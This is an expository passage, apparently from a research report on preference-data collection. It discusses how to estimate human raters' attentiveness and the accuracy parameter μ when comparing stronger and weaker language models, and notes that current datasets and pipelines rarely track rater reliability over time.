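A user's choices alone can't determine both how often the user pays attention and μ, the probability that an attentive user picks the stronger model. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or could be guessing on 80% of comparisons with μ = 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few tens of comparisons judged by engineers or language experts. With 50 comparisons, an estimate of 0.7 has a standard error of 0.065, about a third of the gap between 0.7 and 0.5 on which the method depends. The estimate also goes out of date when either model changes. If the weaker model improves and μ falls from 0.7 to 0.6, a fully attentive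 user will seem to be paying attention only half the time until someone measures μ again.

As of December 2026, no published preference-data pipeline appears to track individual raters' reliability over time without gold questions. RGPO gives each rater one fixed error table. Liu, Wang and colleagues hold attentiveness constant, as do Cai and Li, and the usual β is a single number for each rater. Repeating the checks weekly would produce a series of estimates, but someone would still have to decide how much past data to use, as with any window.

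Outside researchers can do little to fill this gap with existing data. Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used preference data sets lack the repeated items or timing information needed to measure consistency. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, timestamps are often available, but rater identities are less reliably available, and records of breaks, workload and earlier tasks are usually missing.
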